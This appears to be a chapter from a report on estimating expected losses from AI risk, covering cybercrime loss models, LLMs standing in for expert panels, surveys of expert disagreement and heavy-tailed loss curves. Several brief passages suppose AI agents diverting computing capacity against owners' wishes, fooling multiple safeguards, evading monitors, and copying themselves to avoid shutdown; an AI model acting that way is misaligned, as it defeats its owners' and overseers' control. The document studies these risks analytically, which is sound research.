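*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* is the most complete attempt to estimate losses from AI component by component. It models criminals and states that use AI as a tool, so its results are not estimates of harm from misalignment, but they do show what a full calculation of this kind produces.

The team, whose lead author works at the organisation SaferAI, chose nine scenarios, from amateurs who send fraudulent emails to states that steal secrets. In each one, the expected annual damage is the product of four factors:

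$$\text{attackers} \times \text{attacks per attacker} \times \text{chance of success} \times \text{damage per success}$$

The chance of success is itself the product of the chances of getting through each stage of an attack, such as breaking into a network and then moving around inside it. The team took the stages from MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of 14 hacking tactics.

The team first used crime statistics, case studies and reports by security companies to estimate every factor for a world without useful AI. Then it asked how each factor would change if attackers had an AI that could solve particular tasks in two hacking benchmarks. This let the team make estimates for AI systems that do not exist yet. But no data connect a benchmark score to the number of criminals or the success of their attacks, so that connection is a matter of judgement.

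The team's nine human experts judged only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized companies. For the other eight scenarios, the team used Anthropic's language model Claude Sonnet 4.5, which it told to answer as each of five invented cybersecurity specialists. One human expert then checked the answers for implausible values.

To combine the factors, a computer picked one expert at random, drew a value for each factor from that expert's ranges and multiplied the values, then repeated this many times. Drawing every value from the same expert preserves connections between that expert's answers. For example, someone who expects AI to attract more attackers may also expect their attacks to succeed more often.

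Damage per attack was the hardest factor to treat well. The team measured all harm in dollars and asked experts about it in the same way as the other factors. It acknowledges that damage per attack is probably heavy-tailed, and that modelling the rare disasters separately would be better than trusting experts to allow for them in an average. Suppose 999 attacks in 1,000 cost $1 million each and the last costs $10 billion. The average is about $11 million, but an expert who pictures a typical attack will say $1 million. The estimate of expected damage will then be about 11 times too low, even if the team estimates the other three factors accurately.

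One scenario involved criminals who steal passwords and sell them. The team modelled the theft in detail but made only a rough estimate for the next step, when buyers use the passwords and much of the harm occurs. A model of misalignment could easily have the same imbalance, because researchers can test whether an AI system evades its monitors much more easily than they can find out what a hostile system would do to an economy.

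According to the results, AI as capable as the best systems of late 2025 would raise expected damage in seven of the nine scenarios and lower it in the other two, espionage by states and ransomware attacks on large companies. The language model's explanation for the two exceptions was that AI tools might hinder attackers who were already skilled. The team found another likely cause. Some of the original ranges had long upper tails, and the language model often replaced them with narrower, more symmetrical ones. Cutting off an upper tail lowers the mean even if the best guess stays the same, so this change may account for some of the apparent benefit of AI. The team recommends against using its exact figures for decisions.

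### Language models as substitute experts

Nine scenarios required thousands of estimates, and human experts are expensive and slow. Language models could supply the estimates in hours, if their answers were good enough. The cybercrime team could compare the models' estimates directly with people's only in the ransomware scenario.

The language model's probability estimates were within 6% of the human experts' on average and never more than 15% away. For quantities without an upper limit, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, its estimates were up to 70% lower. Multiplying the factors together widens such gaps. For example, three estimates that are each 70% lower give a product 97% lower. For the total increase in risk, the human figure was sometimes more than ten times the model's.

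Nobody knows whether the human experts or the language model came closer to the truth. The experts made mistakes too. One gave an estimate only a third of the value for a world without AI, apparently because they had overlooked that value, and another gave the same answer for every level of AI ability. But the language model was less consistent as the benchmark tasks became harder. For some factors, its estimated effect was smaller for an AI that could solve both the easy and the hard tasks than for one that could solve only the easy ones.

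The five invented specialists also disagreed less than the nine human experts did. This could be real agreement, but it could also be because a single language model wrote all five sets of answers. The human experts' estimates of total risk became more heavy-tailed as the hypothetical AI became more capable, while the language model's estimates showed no clear pattern. A model that matches people on probabilities but not on the size of losses is a poor substitute for them in a survey about catastrophic damage.

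Pinter, an economist at the Bank for International Settlements, used language models on a question closer to misalignment. He collected twelve assessments, three each from Grok 4.7, GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5.5. The scenario covered one year at 10,000 software firms whose AI agents might divert some computing capacity to a task the owners did not want. The models estimated how much the agents would divert if there were no risk of a common loss, meaning an event that destroys at least 5% of total output. They also estimated the probability of such a loss if the agents diverted 10% of capacity, and the share of income that would remain afterwards.

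| Estimate | Central answers | Adverse answers |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of a common loss at 10% diversion | 0.5% to 2.5% | 8% to 30% |
| Income remaining after the loss | 80% to 90% | 25% to 60% |

Pinter entered the central answers into his economic model, which gave diversion of 1.0% to 6.6% of capacity and a probability of a common loss between 0.1% and 1.3%. Multiplying each probability by the share of income lost gives an expected loss between 0.012% and 0.24% of income, a twentyfold range.

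The twelve assessments are not independent. All six labelled Gemini or Grok imply a larger expected loss than any of the six labelled Claude or GPT, mainly because they include higher estimates of how much capacity agents would divert. Asking each model another hundred times would make the averages more precise but would not show which pair of models is right.

At 10% diversion, the central answers imply an expected loss of at most 0.36% of income. Combining the most severe adverse probability with the lowest remaining income implies 22.5%, more than 60 times as much. But the models gave a separate range for each quantity, so the ranges don't show how likely two bad values are to occur together. Pinter also collected 36 scenarios from the models, two of which imply probabilities of a common loss of about 68% and 83%.

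None of this is expert evidence about losses from misalignment. The models may be reproducing published surveys of experts, and they have no track record on such losses. Pinter could not verify the models' exact versions or settings. He presents the exercise as exploratory and points out that the low diversion in his results comes largely from the language models' assumptions. Such an exercise is still an easy way to test a questionnaire before experts spend weeks on it, and to find out which assumptions affect the result most.

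### Missing scenarios and errors that multiply

The best argument for splitting a loss estimate into parts is that it shows where experts disagree. Two experts who put the expected loss at $1 billion and $100 billion may agree on how often AI agents will escape control and differ only on how much damage follows. Someone else can then substitute their own damage estimate and recalculate the total.

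But the total covers only the scenarios on the list. The cybercrime team says that completely new kinds of attack would need a different method, and that its nine scenarios do not add up to worldwide cyber risk because it often had to narrow a scenario to estimate it accurately. Misalignment makes this problem worse because, as Carpenter and colleagues point out, a misaligned system may prefer harmful actions that humans have not imagined and so will not be watching for. They suggest keeping some scenarios secret from AI systems, though this would make it harder for outside experts to check the estimates.

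An analyst could ask the experts what share of the total risk the listed scenarios cover, then scale up the loss estimate to match. If they say half, the analyst doubles it. This is better than assuming the list is complete, but it relies on the kind of overall judgement the method was meant to avoid.

Errors in the parts also multiply. Suppose a loss is the product of five factors and each estimate is wrong by a factor of two. If the errors are independent, some estimates will be too high and others too low, and the product will typically be wrong by a factor of about five. If the errors are all in the same direction, the product will be wrong by a factor of 32. This is a real risk when one person estimates all five factors, because someone who is too relaxed about AI will probably underestimate every one.

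Even perfect estimates of the parts can produce the wrong total if the analyst treats connected events as independent. Suppose a developer has three safeguards against a misaligned system and each fails 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, all three fail together 0.1% of the time. If a system that can fool one safeguard can always fool the others, all three fail together 10% of the time, which is 100 times as often. Pinter gives an example from ordinary software, where a single faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike was followed by network disruptions at 759 of 2,232 US hospitals. A model in which hospitals fail independently would have given that a probability of almost zero.

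The compound Poisson model also assumes that events arrive independently. Carpenter and colleagues accept that real attacks may come in bursts, for instance after someone discovers a new weakness, and that damage to power grids can spread to financial markets. The earlier example had one $100 billion incident every 20 years on average. If these incidents instead come in bursts of five, once every 100 years on average, the expected loss stays the same, but the chance of losing at least $500 billion within five years rises from about 1 in 150,000 to about 1 in 20. A government that has to survive the worst five years therefore has to account for bursts, even though someone who needs only the average loss can ignore them.

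Analysts can build such connections into a simulation, but they need estimates of how strong the connections are, which experts may find harder to give than the original probabilities. A simpler check is to also ask the same experts to estimate the overall loss. If their separate answers combine to $20 billion but their overall estimate is $500 billion, the analyst can ask whether the list leaves out most of what worries them or whether they haven't thought through what their overall estimate implies.

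## Why answers differ by orders of magnitude

Suppose one expert puts the chance of a disaster from misaligned AI at 1%, expects it to kill a million people and values each death at $3 million. Another says 10%, 100 million people and $10 million. Multiplying each expert's three estimates gives expected losses of $30 billion and $100 trillion. The second is more than 3,000 times the first, though the experts differ by at most a factor of 100 on any one estimate.

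A whole panel can spread much further. Assume that the experts' answers for each of these three quantities follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. Let the standard deviation be 1 power of ten for the probability, 1 for the physical severity and 1.5 for the value per unit of harm. (A standard deviation of 1 means that about two thirds of the experts are within a factor of ten of the middle answer.) If the three quantities vary independently, the standard deviation of their product, in powers of ten, is

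$$\sqrt{1^2 + 1^2 + 1.5^2} \approx 2.1$$

Within the middle 90% of experts' answers, the highest expected loss is about six million times the lowest.

The three standard deviations are invented, but they are not unreasonably large. For severity, a standard deviation of 1 makes the middle 90% of estimates about as wide as the range from 4 million deaths to 8 billion. For value, a standard deviation of 1.5 gives a range of 4.9 powers of ten, close to the 4.7 covered by the earlier prices for extinction, which run from $22 quadrillion to $1 sextillion. Assuming independence may understate the spread, since someone who thinks a disaster is likely may also expect it to be large. With a correlation of 0.5 between probability and severity, the factor of six million rises to about 35 million.

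If everyone used the same value per unit of harm, the factor would fall to about 45,000. Organisers can do this by how they word the question, without changing anyone's mind about AI.

### Different events under the same name

In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues asked about an "existential catastrophe" from AI. They meant extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, in which world output stays below $1 trillion a year or the population stays below a million. AI Impacts' question about extinction also covers permanent disempowerment, even if people live well. An expert who gives 0.1% to extinction and 10% to permanent disempowerment in which people live well would answer 0.1% to the first question and 10.1% to the second.

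Experts can also interpret the same question differently. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that members of their Delphi panel may have focused on different kinds of harm.

Experts also disagree about which catastrophes count as caused by AI. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 panel, the median expert attributed about two thirds of all global catastrophic risk this century to AI if progress is rapid, and roughly 30% if it is slow. Those who gave AI a large share argued that it is becoming so involved in every route to catastrophe that one without AI is hard to imagine. Others treated the main non-AI risks as separate. If a false alarm from an AI system started a nuclear war, the first group might attribute the deaths to AI and the second to nuclear war.

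*Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a policy institute at Georgetown University, gives a simpler example. Suppose you know that one side of a die has a star and that three more sides might have one. It is reasonable to answer 1/6 if someone asks how confident you are that a star *will* come up, and 4/6 if they ask whether one *could*. CSET recommends reporting both numbers, which it calls belief and plausibility, because people are mostly ignorant about AI risk and have no known odds to work from. A researcher might have grounds to expect catastrophe in 0.1% of futures and be unable to rule it out in 20%. She could give either number, depending on how she reads the question.

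Better definitions would remove some of this spread. *Why They Disagree*, a working paper on debates about AI on Lex Fridman's podcast, sorts the speakers' premises into definitional, factual, causal and moral ones. Rewording can resolve disagreements only about the definitional premises.

### Eight weeks of argument

Rosenberg and colleagues tried to find out how much disagreement remains when people have time to understand each other. In April and May 2023 they ran an adversarial collaboration, a joint project between people who disagree, with 22 participants. The eleven "concerned" participants were specialists recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by others in the effective altruism movement. The eleven sceptics were nine superforecasters and two specialists.

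For eight weeks the participants read background material, made forecasts and argued online and in video calls. The median sceptic worked for 80 hours and the median concerned participant for 31. Their main task was to find cruxes, the questions whose answers would most change their probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100. Most of those answers were due by 2030.

The concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, so the ratio between them shrank from 250 to about 167. Persuasion explains only part of this small change. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because AI risk had begun to get attention from policymakers and the public after the release of GPT-4.

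Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't seem to be the cause of the disagreement. These participants aren't unusually stubborn either. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* collected the experiences of scholars who had taken part in such projects. About 34% reported that beliefs had shifted, 24% reported that they had not, and most of the rest gave answers too complicated to classify either way.

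One of the best cruxes was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find by 2030 that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. A demonstration would worry the sceptics, who put little trust in theoretical arguments, while years without one would make the concerned group somewhat less worried. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that, for the median pair of opponents, learning the answer would narrow the gap by about 5% on average, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

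Other questions did less to narrow the disagreement, partly because different evidence would change each camp's views. The concerned group's top cruxes were about alignment and alignment research, while the sceptics' were about lethal technologies and AI systems that seek power in harmful ways. Near-term economic effects and most measures of AI progress were weak cruxes, though they take up much of the public debate.

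### Agreement on powerful AI, disagreement about what follows

Both camps expected powerful AI this century. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people at cognitive work in more than 95% of economically relevant fields, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. The camps disagreed about how soon AI would go far beyond human abilities, how often it would develop goals that might lead to extinction, how hard it would be for an advanced AI to kill everyone, and how well society would respond.

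Moderate disagreements on those four points are enough to produce the whole gap. In this invented example, each probability assumes that the conditions above it hold.

| Condition, by 2100 | Concerned | Sceptical |
|---|---|---|
| AI far surpasses people in all relevant fields | 80% | 30% |
| It has goals that could lead to extinction | 50% | 10% |
| It is able to kill everyone | 70% | 20% |
| Society fails to prevent it | 70% | 20% |
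| All four | about 20% | 0.12% |

The two differ by no more than a factor of five on any single line. A sceptic persuaded on only one line would still end up below 1%, which may partly explain why a good argument about one step moved people so little.

Much of the gap disappears when the question covers a longer period and more kinds of bad outcome. Rosenberg and colleagues asked about the next thousand years and included outcomes such as misalignment halving the population or average well-being falling below 4 out of 10. The median was 40% for the concerned group and 30% for the sceptics. Because both changes were made together, we can't tell how much of the convergence came from each. Timing clearly matters, though, since the concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450.

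Discounting future losses would bring this gap back in an estimate of expected loss. At a 3% annual rate, a loss in 2450 counts for about 1/160,000 as much as the same loss in 2045.

Different values can't explain the gap between 0.12% and 20%, because the question asked only for a probability. Some sceptics also seemed to largely agree with their opponents about how serious a given risk was. One called a 1% risk high, and another thought a 1% chance that 60% of humanity would die called for the same policy response as a 25% chance.

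The camps started from different views of history. Sceptics pointed out that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group thought of the large mammals that died out on most continents when humans arrived. The concerned group was also more willing to trust arguments with many logical steps. For both groups, one highly informative crux was whether their own peers would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is probably because a change of mind among trusted peers would signal surprising new information. But it also means that eleven members of one camp provide fewer than eleven independent judgements.

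In an older survey from climate economics, experts disagreed about damage even though the question fixed its cause. The economist William Nordhaus asked 19 experts to estimate the economic damage from specified amounts of warming, and published the results in 1994. The natural scientists' estimates were 20 to 30 times those of mainstream economists. Differing temperature forecasts can't explain the gap, because everyone was judging the same warming. However, there were so few people in each discipline that inviting a couple of different experts might have changed the ratio considerably. In Pindyck's much larger survey, the climate scientists' average price for carbon was less than twice the economists'.

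No comparable divide has appeared among AI experts so far. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025) reports no systematic differences between computer scientists, economists, industry professionals and policy professionals. However, that comparison relies heavily on forecasts of AI progress, whereas a gap like the one Nordhaus found would show up in questions about damage.

### Who agrees to answer

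Half of the researchers in the 2023 AI Impacts survey put the risk of extinction or disempowerment at 5% or less, but the mean was 16.2%, so the other half must have averaged at least 27%. When answers are this skewed, the mean depends heavily on how many worried people reply.

A survey's mean can be too high if worried researchers are more likely to reply. If 100 of 1,000 researchers put the risk at 50% and the other 900 put it at 1%, the mean for the whole group is 5.9%. If 40% of the worried researchers reply but only 10% of the others do, the mean among respondents is 16%. The median is 1% in both cases, so it is less affected by this bias, but it does not reflect the minority's view at all.

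The Harvard audience was an even more selected group. It had come to hear Nate Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, speak in March 2026. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that the median answer before the talk was in the 40% to 60% band among the 89 people, out of about 180, who completed surveys both before and after it.

An hour later, after a talk, a discussion in which the moderator raised counterarguments, and audience questions, the median was in the 60–80% band. People who had heard only a little about the subject before raised their answers by 12 points on average. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their answers and none raised them. Some newcomers may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker, even though the survey was anonymous. Together with the eight-week project, in which experienced people hardly changed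 their answers, the event suggests that a briefing before a survey could change newcomers' answers far more than specialists'.

Selection also affects which figures reach the public, because researchers who think the risk of catastrophe is high have more reason to resign over it than those who put it at 0.1%. In September 2026, a resignation post by the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon drew more than 110 million views on X. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes people's alarm when they found that AI researchers were discussing odds of catastrophe of 10%, 20% or more.

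### Buttons, sliders and small numbers

The same person may give a different probability if the survey's answer format changes. AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* polled around 570 members of the American public about the chance that very advanced AI would cause extinction or substantial disempowerment. Respondents typed a number, moved a slider or pressed a button marked with a range, and those who used buttons gave substantially lower answers. Two of the buttons read "under 1%" and "1–5%", which may have made low answers seem more acceptable. Across all formats, the mean was 24% and the median 11%.

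Participants then read an argument and answered again. In the first round, each argument came with counterarguments, and 21 people lowered their probability while 7 raised it. In the main round, which left out the counterarguments, 20% raised it and 15% lowered it. As a control, some people read that AI might contribute a great deal to music production, presented as a reason to fear for humanity. People rated this the third most compelling of the eleven arguments. AI Impacts calls the poll small and scrappy, and some answers may have changed only because people couldn't put the slider in the same place twice. Still, people found the music argument more compelling than most of the others, which suggests that small changes in the public's answers don't mean much.

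The organisers of the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament surveyed the public and found that answers depended more than they had expected on whether people responded in percentages or in odds, such as 1 in 10,000. Odds make it easier to state a probability below 1% without rounding it. The format probably affects specialists and superforecasters less because they have more practice, but other things may influence them. One tournament participant suspected that many others had taken a published estimate of 10%, quoted in the background material, as the highest respectable answer and stayed below it.

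Wording has produced at least one inconsistent result among researchers. In AI Impacts' 2022 survey, the median probability that AI advances would cause extinction or similar disempowerment was 5%. A narrower question counted only cases where humans had lost control of advanced AI, yet half of those who answered it gave 10% or more, as *No, 50% of AI researchers don't believe there is a 10% risk* (2023) points out. The narrower event can't be more likely than the broader one that includes it. Different people answered the two questions, so no one necessarily contradicted themselves, and rounding may again explain much of the difference. Only 162 of the 4,271 people AI Impacts contacted answered the narrower question. The article treats this as a 4% response rate, which is too low because AI Impacts gave different questions to different respondents.

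Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports the broader complaint that merely asking AI researchers for a probability of extinction promotes the idea that AI is an existential threat. This effect may well raise some answers, but it can't easily explain why people who receive identical questions give answers that differ by a factor of 100.

Coarse scales, by contrast, hide differences. The lowest band in the Harvard survey was "under 5%", and the analysis counted every answer in it as 2.5%, about 20 times the sceptics' 0.12% in the adversarial collaboration. On such a scale, an expert who estimates 4% and another who estimates 0.01% give the same answer, although their expected losses differ by a factor of 400 if they agree on everything else.

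### Do specialists know more, or worry more?

The 2022 tournament brought together 169 specialists and superforecasters from June to October. According to *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the median specialist gave a 20% chance of a global catastrophe from any cause by 2100 and a 6% chance of human extinction from any cause. The median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. The gap was proportionally wider for extinction. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that specialists were especially pessimistic about AI over the long run. After four months of discussion, with rewards for persuasive arguments, neither group had materially changed the other's views.

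Specialists may understand something that generalists miss, or people who already fear AI may be more likely to become specialists in its dangers. Selection was part of the adversarial collaboration's design, so its 20% estimate can't represent AI specialists in general. The tournament recruited more widely, and the outcomes of some of its forecasts are now known.

The specialists did better at forecasting AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares the probabilities each group had assigned to results that AI systems later achieved.

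| Result | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The specialists gave each of the four results two to four times the probability that the other forecasters did. Together, the results favour the specialists' view of AI progress by perhaps 4 to 1. The odds would be about 65 to 1 if the results were independent, but they are far from independent because the same unexpectedly fast improvement in language models drove all four. The specialists themselves had given each result less than a 50% chance.

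Climate technology progressed more slowly than either group expected. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, when the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median specialist $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and specialists 0.60 million. Specialists expected faster progress than superforecasters did in both AI and climate technology, which made them more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology. This pattern seems to reflect general optimism about technology as much as superior knowledge.

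On the 38 of 172 questions that had resolved, the two groups were about equally accurate. The Forecasting Research Institute found no significant correlation between participants' accuracy on these questions and their views of long-term risks. If specialists feared AI because they understood the world better, more accurate forecasters should have been more worried. The result is only weak evidence against that explanation, because many of the questions had nothing to do with AI and individuals failed to beat a rule that predicted no change.

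There is some evidence for selection, or at least for beliefs that escape correction. Karger and colleagues found that people highly concerned about AI risk made extreme long-run forecasts but not extreme short-run ones. On long-run questions, they also overestimated how worried other people were. Karger and colleagues suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their views when events are unlikely to embarrass them. But someone who believes that AI becomes dangerous only after it surpasses people would also make ordinary short-run forecasts and alarming long-run ones, so the pattern also fits a sincere and well-informed theory.

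Members of each group also disagree with one another. In a later panel, superforecasters' median forecast for a difficult programming benchmark was low, but a quarter of them expected AI to reach at least 60% accuracy by 2030, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*.

The resolved forecasts therefore give a reason to trust specialists somewhat more on the speed of AI progress. But speed accounted for less of the disagreement than what powerful AI would do once it existed. On one of the tournament questions that resolve in 2030, specialists gave a 9% chance, and superforecasters 1%, that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Even if he does, the two groups could still disagree about whether it is likely to kill anyone.

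## How a few extreme outcomes dominate the average

Two analysts can take the same answers from the same expert and report expected losses that differ by a factor of 50 or more. Experts usually describe the range of losses they can picture, and the analyst fits a curve to estimate the rest. When the distribution has a heavy tail, most of the expected loss comes from the part the analyst estimated.

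### Power laws and the tail index

In a power law, the exceedance probability falls by the same proportion each time the loss grows tenfold. The simplest version is the Pareto distribution, which has a minimum loss *m* and, for any larger amount *x*,

$$P(L > x) = \left(\frac{m}{x}\right)^{\alpha}$$

The exponent α is the tail index. When the loss grows tenfold, the chance of exceeding it falls a hundredfold if α is 2, tenfold if α is 1, and only about threefold if α is 0.5.

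The expected loss is the area under this curve, and we can add it up in bands, such as $1 billion to $10 billion and $10 billion to $100 billion. Each band is ten times as wide as the one below, while the curve's height shrinks by a factor of 10 to the power α. At an index of 2, each band therefore adds a tenth as much as the one before, and the sum settles down. At an index of 1, every band adds the same amount, so the sum grows forever. At 0.5, each band adds about three times as much as the one below it. The mean is therefore infinite at an index of 1 or below, and above 1 it is

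$$E[L] = \frac{\alpha\, m}{\alpha - 1}$$

With a minimum loss of $1 billion, the mean is $2 billion at an index of 2, $11 billion at 1.1 and $101 billion at 1.01. When the mean is infinite, the average of more and more losses never settles on a value, even if every loss is finite.

The lognormal curve, a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, falls more and more steeply as losses grow. Its mean is always finite, though it can be many times the median. Nordhaus (2010) points out in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* that economists have no agreed definition of a fat tail. Some count the lognormal as fat-tailed, while others count only power laws.

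### One expert, several averages

Suppose an expert says that if misaligned AI causes a serious incident, the median loss is $10 billion and the 95% quantile is $1 trillion. An analyst who fits a lognormal curve needs its standard deviation on the logarithmic scale, σ. The 95% point of a bell curve lies 1.645 standard deviations above the middle, so

$$\sigma = \frac{\ln 100}{1.645} \approx 2.8, \qquad E[L] = \$10\text{ billion} \times e^{\sigma^2/2} \approx \$504\text{ billion}$$

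Another analyst fits a Pareto curve to the expert's two points. Between them, the loss grows by a factor of 100 and the exceedance probability falls by a factor of 10, from 50% to 5%. The tail index is therefore 0.5, because the square root of 100 is 10. The fitted curve has a minimum loss of $2.5 billion and an infinite mean.

Since no real loss is infinite, the second analyst might impose a cap *M* and count any larger loss as equal to it. At an index of 0.5, the mean is then

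$$2\sqrt{mM} - m$$

The average is $2.2 trillion if costs are capped at $500 trillion, about four years of world output, and $28 trillion if the cap is $80 quadrillion, based on valuing eight billion lives at $10 million each.

| Curve | Cap on losses | Expected loss, given an incident |
|---|---|---|
| Lognormal | $500 trillion | $0.46 trillion |
| Lognormal | None | $0.50 trillion |
| Pareto | $500 trillion | $2.2 trillion |
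| Pareto | $80 quadrillion | $28 trillion |
| Pareto | None | Infinite |

The expert's answers are the same in every row. If the chance of an incident is 10%, every finite figure shrinks tenfold, but the ratios between them stay the same. Applying the cap by treating losses above $500 trillion as impossible, instead of counting them as $500 trillion, would halve the third figure to $1.1 trillion.

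Nordhaus suggests a test for how much rare, extreme events matter to a problem. A planner, for example, might have to decide how far from a geological fault people may build. The planner first ignores earthquakes that happen less than once a century, then repeats the analysis, including rarer and rarer ones. If the safe distance changes a lot but eventually settles, Nordhaus calls the problem weakly tail dominant. If it keeps growing, the problem is strongly tail dominant. The same test on the two uncapped curves gives the following expected losses.

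| Ignoring the worst | Lognormal | Pareto |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 incidents | $0.16 trillion | $0.25 trillion |
| 1 in 1,000 | $0.31 trillion | $2.5 trillion |
| 1 in 10,000 | $0.41 trillion | $25 trillion |
| 1 in 100,000 | $0.47 trillion | $250 trillion |

The lognormal estimate of the mean converges, but slowly. Losses above $1 trillion account for 88% of the mean, but the expert said only that they have a 5% chance. Half of the mean comes from losses above $25 trillion, which occur in about one incident in 390 under this curve.

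Asking for the 99% quantile would help the analyst to choose a curve, since the lognormal puts it at $6.7 trillion and the Pareto at $25 trillion, but few experts could claim to know the worst 1% of incidents to within a factor of four. The Pareto curve also gives an infinite mean to any expert whose 95% quantile is at least ten times the median. An expert with a median of $10 billion meets that condition by giving a 5% chance of losses above $100 billion, which isn't an extreme opinion about AI. A lognormal fitted to the same answers has a mean of $27 billion.

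### Extinction as a separate lump of probability

The Pareto curve gives a probability of about 1 in 5,700 to losses at or above the $80 quadrillion cap. Losses that large in effect mean human extinction, which the expert never mentioned, yet they account for half of the $28 trillion average. The analyst would do better to ask directly how likely an incident is to end in extinction and model that probability separately from the curve.

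Call that probability *q* and suppose the lognormal curve describes every other incident. In trillions of dollars,

$$E[L] = (1-q) \times 0.5 + q \times 80{,}000$$

| Chance that an incident ends in extinction | Expected loss, given an incident |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1 million | $0.58 trillion |
| 1 in 100,000 | $1.3 trillion |
| 1 in 10,000 | $8.5 trillion |
| 1 in 1,000 | $81 trillion |

This mean is always finite. But once *q* is above about 1 in 160,000, extinction contributes more than all the other losses together, and as *q* rises further, the mean soon becomes almost proportional to it. An analyst can't work out *q* from the median and the 95% quantile, because both hardly change with *q*.

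Two people who agree on what a catastrophe would cost can still expect very different losses if they disagree about its probability. If the sceptical and concerned groups in Rosenberg and colleagues' project put the same cost on a catastrophe, the 167-fold gap between their probabilities becomes a 167-fold gap in expected loss.

A lump is still easier to argue about than a capped power law, because readers can see its one probability and one cost and replace either with their own. In a Pareto curve, both are implicit in the exponent and the cap. But the lump can't replace the curve altogether, because someone still has to estimate the probability of disasters between an ordinary incident and extinction, such as one that kills 100 million people.

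### Why a larger panel does not settle it

If 1,000 experts all gave $10 billion and $1 trillion for the two quantiles, the analyst would know the panel's opinion on them almost exactly. The expected loss would still be $0.5 trillion under one curve and infinite under the other. A larger panel reduces the sampling error in the answers, but it adds no information about quantiles the analyst didn't ask about.

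When a single outcome such as extinction accounts for most of the expected loss, the difficulty is that experts may share the same error. Suppose the true chance of extinction is 1 in 10,000, but experts who have read the same papers estimate it at 1 in 1,000 on average. Surveying more of them narrows the confidence interval around the wrong number, and the estimated expected loss stays nearly ten times too high.

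Experts also disagree most about the quantities that determine the tail. In the ransomware Delphi exercise in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, their estimates of AI's effect on the number of attackers and attempts and on the damage varied much more than their estimates of its effect on probabilities.

Records of real incidents would be better evidence than opinions, but they would take a long time to become useful. With the Pareto curve above, the largest of ten losses is typically about $560 billion, which alone brings the average loss per incident to at least $56 billion. The largest of 100 is typically about $52 trillion, which brings the average to at least $520 billion. The average would therefore rise with more data instead of settling. For a lump, the evidence would mostly consist of years in which nothing happened, and it takes about 30,000 such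 years to show with 95% confidence that a constant annual probability is below 1 in 10,000.

### Weitzman's dismal theorem

Economists had a version of this argument about climate change. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, Weitzman (2009) set out what he called the dismal theorem. According to the theorem, under certain conditions society's expected loss from an open-ended catastrophe has no upper limit, however much evidence people have collected.

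Let *C* be future consumption per person, with today's level set at 1, and let *Y* be its logarithm. Suppose *Y* follows a bell curve with a known mean and a standard deviation *s*. If people knew *s*, they could treat a near-total collapse as so improbable that it hardly affected the average.

But nobody knows *s*, so people have to estimate it from *n* past observations and a prior, meaning their beliefs before seeing those observations. In Weitzman's prior, the probability of a large *s* falls as a power of *s*, with an exponent *k* that measures how much people already know. A forecast that accounts for this uncertainty averages over every value of *s* that the evidence leaves open. Most of the resulting curve looks like the original bell curve, but it has heavier tails because large values of *s* are unlikely but can't be ruled out.

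In Weitzman's main example, the result is Student's *t* distribution, whose tail is a power law with an exponent that grows with *n* + *k*. More evidence thins the tail, but no finite amount makes the distribution a bell curve. With ten degrees of freedom, which corresponds to a modest amount of evidence, an outcome six units below the middle has a probability of about 1 in 15,000, compared with about 1 in a billion for a standard bell curve.

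The theorem also needs an assumption about how much people value consumption when they have almost none. Economists often assume that the value of one more unit, its marginal utility, is

$$U'(C) = C^{-\eta}$$

where η measures aversion to risk. If η is 2, a person reduced to 1% of today's consumption values an extra dollar 10,000 times as much as a person does today. At zero consumption the value is infinite.

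Weitzman then asks how much people would give up now to have one guaranteed extra unit in the future. With β as the discount factor and *f* as the forecast for *Y*, the answer is

$$E[M] = \beta \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} e^{-\eta y} f(y)\,dy$$

As *y* falls towards minus infinity, consumption approaches zero and the exponential term grows without bound. If *f* is a bell curve, the probabilities shrink even faster and the integral is finite, but if *f* has a power-law tail, they shrink too slowly and the integral is infinite. Changing the discount rate doesn't make the integral finite, because any positive β multiplied by infinity is infinite.

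Weitzman didn't claim that anyone should pay an infinite price. He removed the infinity by putting a floor under consumption, which he linked to a number λ. For an individual, λ is the value of a statistical life divided by yearly consumption, and he took it to be about 100. For a whole civilisation he thought it should be much higher. If η is 2, the floor is

$$D = \frac{1}{1+\lambda}$$

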